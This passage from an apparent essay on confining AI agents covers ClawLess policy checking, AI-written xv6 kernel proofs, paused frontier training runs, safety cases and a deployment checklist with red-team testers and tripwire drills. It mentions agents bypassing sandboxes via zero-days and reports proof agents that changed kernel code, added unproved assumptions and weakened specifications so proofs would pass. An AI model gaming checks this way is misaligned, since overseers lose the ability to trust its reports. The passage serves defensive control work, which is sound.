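*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for confining agents, which assumes that an agent can attack any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious. The design starts with a policy, which an administrator writes as rules in formal logic. One rule lets the agent use a credential without reading it. Another stops the agent from sending anything out once it has read a sensitive file. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks whether a proposed configuration breaks any rule. For example, if a developer lets the agent run downloaded scripts outside their sandbox, the solver reports a violation.

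ClawLess then translates the policy into rules about system calls, which gVisor and BPF enforce. BPF is a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Lu and colleagues assume that this software and the hardware have no flaws, though they admit that no software or hardware is flawless. They also exclude attacks on the processor's internal design and attempts to overload the system, and they report no experiments. The solver can therefore show that a configuration follows the rules, but someone still has to choose the right rules, and an agent with a zero-day in gVisor could bypass them.

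### Cheaper proofs

Most software has no such proofs, mainly because they are expensive to produce. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. In 2026, AI agents made comparable work much cheaper.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used them to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is little more than half a person-year. They found ten bugs in the kernel. Their proof covers start-up code, assembly and several processor cores, all of which the seL4 proofs leave out.

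The comparison with seL4 is not exact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who designed the main abstractions themselves and typed about 6,000 instructions to the agents. They also have not proved that one process cannot leak data to another, the property that matters most for keeping agents apart. Their result shows what proofs now require, but xv6 is not yet a sandbox for hostile agents.

For the testing sequence, the time needed to repeat a proof matters more than the time needed for the first one. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. Redoing the proof took a median of 35 minutes of agent time, and about 12 hours in the slowest case. A company could feasibly repeat a proof like this after every change.

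*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a similar result for a just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code while it runs. One researcher guided AI agents that wrote and verified the compiler in four weeks.

AI-written proofs avoid much of the difficulty with AI testers, because the proof checker can reject a bad proof whatever the agent's abilities or motives. Staff still have to make sure that the agent has proved the right thing. One of the MIT agents could not complete a proof because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. Others weakened specifications to make them easier to prove. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the point that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

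The amount that people still have to check can be fairly small. The xv6 project has about 1.6 million lines of proof and generated files, but the statement of its main theorem depends on only 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus the outside model of the processor. People have to read those lines and the list of assumptions, and can leave the rest to the checker.

| Project | What the proof establishes | What people still have to trust |
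|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel follows its specification and can enforce isolation | Hardware, start-up code, some assembly, the company's configuration |
| ClawLess | The agent's permissions obey the written rules | gVisor, BPF, hardware, the choice of rules |
| xv6 | The kernel keeps working correctly even when it runs unverified programs | The hardware model, the proof checker, and isolation against data leaks |

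### Evidence for running a stronger agent

In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026). It reviewed other paused work case by case. AISI also paused its riskiest evaluations and named in advance the three changes it would make before resuming them, which makes those conditions harder to relax as a deadline approaches.

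In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a **safety case**, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Results from smaller runs can also fail to predict such behaviour, as the jump on Zero Energy showed.

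Suppose the supplier offers the invoicing company a more capable model. Before using it, the company should have:

- passing results for every invariant, including those that assume the agent has taken over the mirror
- attacks on a copy of the environment by testers at least as capable as the new model, with a larger budget than the agent will have, and successful retests of every repair
- enough clean trials of the new model, in the harness it will use, for the number of real jobs planned
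- a drill in which staff notice a tripwire alarm and stop every copy in time
- an estimate of the worst loss if all of this turns out to be wrong, and a manager who accepts it

The company may have no tester as capable as the new model except the model itself. In that case, it can have the new model test the defences, alongside older models from other developers, before giving the new model any real work. It can treat a report of no flaws as weak evidence that the defences are sound. It can also ask the supplier for results from tests that it could not afford to run.

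The company should start with a small number of real jobs. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate implies at most 0.3 expected failures in 300 real jobs, provided the trials resembled the work. If its monitoring would have detected a failure, the company can add those jobs to its count and then allow more. If the evidence is insufficient, it can keep using the old model, which already repairs the invoicing tests.
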